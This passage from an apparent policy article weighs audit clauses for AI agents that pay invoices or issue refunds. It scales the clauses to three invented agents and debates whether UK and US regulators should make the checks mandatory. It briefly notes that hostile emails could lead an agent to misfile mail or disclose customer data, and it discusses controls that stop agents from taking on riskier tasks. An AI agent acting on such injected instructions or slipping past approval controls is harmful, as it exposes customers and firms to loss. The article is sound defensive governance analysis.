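Suppose the approval expired at 16:00 and the second signature arrived at 16:20. The payment fails clause 4, even though the right supplier received the right amount. The finding is still useful, because the same fault would let through a manager's approval after the circumstances it was given for had changed. A false bill from a real supplier could pass all eight clauses, so a clean audit doesn't show that the company owed every amount it paid.

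### Scaling the requirement to the risk

Many agents don't need all eight clauses. The FCA also leaves firms to scale its examples to their own use of AI. It expects more as AI becomes more autonomous and a business depends on it more, in the reading of Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). For three agents at the invented company, the split could look like this:

| Clause | Sorts support emails into folders | Refunds up to $50 to the original card | Pays supplier invoices |
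|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Sources | No | Order number only | Yes |
| 3. Permitted sources | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Approval | No | Only above a daily total | Yes |
| 5. Changes | No | Check that nobody has already refunded the order | Yes |
| 6. Storage | Step log for six months | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Testing | Before launch | Yes | Yes |
| 8. Tracing and reporting | Named person only | Yes | Yes |

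The sorting agent has one tool, which moves an email between folders in a single mailbox. A hostile email could cause the agent to misfile that email or another one, and an employee could move it back. The agent can't send or delete emails or open links, so a source rule would have no payment or disclosure to prevent. Recording where each folder name came from wouldn't be worth the effort.

An auditor could check this agent in an hour or two. The main test is trying to send an email with the agent's credentials. If the email goes through, the company has put the agent in the wrong column. The auditor would also ask for a log entry from five months earlier and call the person responsible.

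The company has to repeat the classification whenever the agent gains a tool. If a developer adds `send_reply`, a stranger's email could lead the agent to disclose a customer's details. The source and approval clauses would therefore have to be in place before the tool goes live. The six agencies also want mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

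### Should such checks be mandatory?

Supporters of a legal requirement mainly appeal to accountability. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, welcomed the industry's work on evidence from agents but said that regulation would be needed to support long-term trust (Biometric Update, *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*). She was discussing who bears the loss when an agent makes a fraudulent purchase. Protection currently comes from credit card rules, and the law on delegation was written for human representatives.

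The six agencies describe the same difficulty but do not call for a mandate. In one of their scenarios, several AI agents work together to approve a payment or update a record and make a mistake. The logs are scattered across the agents, so it is hard to assign responsibility or demonstrate compliance.

A common requirement would also make companies' evidence comparable. Two companies might each report that people approve all their large payments. That could mean that the clerk who made the request clicked "yes" in the agent's chat, or that two managers signed the exact payment on their phones. A bank or insurer can't tell which unless both companies have to pass the same test.

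The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) proposes requiring agents to have a behavioural safety certificate, linked to insurance, before they may act in sensitive contexts. The certificate covers the agent, whereas source and approval records cover each action. A certified agent could still pay the wrong account, and the certificate wouldn't help explain why.

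The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, told NIST that the public and businesses would adopt agents more readily once developers had dealt with the security problems. This prediction is relevant to the usual objection that rules slow adoption, but it supports better security whether or not the law requires it.

The FCA has chosen not to write new rules. Its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that his priority was to make full use of existing powers, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He left open whether the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move for AI tools that give financial information.

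TheCityUK, which represents UK financial services, told the FCA's review of AI in retail finance that its members wanted clarity on how existing rules apply but differed on what that should involve. Some saw value in non-binding examples, while others wanted any clarification to address clearly defined problems backed by evidence.

Immature standards are the most concrete reason for caution. A community group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops online identity standards, told NIST that agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all ten tenets. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads its digital identity work, said standards are normally much more mature when his centre starts a project like this one. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* cites a draft on agent authorisation and notes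 that it is one group's work in progress, not an internet standard.

This is a good argument against making one file format or protocol compulsory now. It is weaker against a rule on results, such as "show who approved this payment and where the account number came from", because a company could meet that with its own software. But auditors would then have to learn each company's format, and some of the comparability that supporters want would be lost.

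Small firms can fairly object to the cost, because a gateway, signing keys and outside timestamps cost much the same for 10 invoices a week as for 400. The six agencies acknowledge that agents produce large and often repetitive logs, and they recommend ways to store them efficiently. A threshold based on what an agent can do would exempt a firm whose agent only sorts emails, but a small firm whose agent pays large bills would still need the checks and would probably have to buy them from a supplier.

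Privacy is harder to settle, because keeping records longer gives an auditor more evidence but also retains more personal data. Ojewale and colleagues warn about monitoring staff, so any mandate would need to limit who may read the records and for what purpose.

The FCA warns firms against treating human oversight as a box-ticking exercise, and NIST is similarly concerned about approvals that people click by reflex. A mandate that only counted approvals could make this worse, since a company would pass by collecting more of them. Clauses that an auditor tests by attempting a forbidden payment are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, though the test still can't show that a manager read the card.

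The way firms use agents now is a reason to act fairly soon. In a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The FCA also found that firms which added governance after deployment were left with gaps in accountability. If a narrow requirement for agents that move money were introduced soon, many of these firms could build their payment systems to meet it instead of having to change them later.
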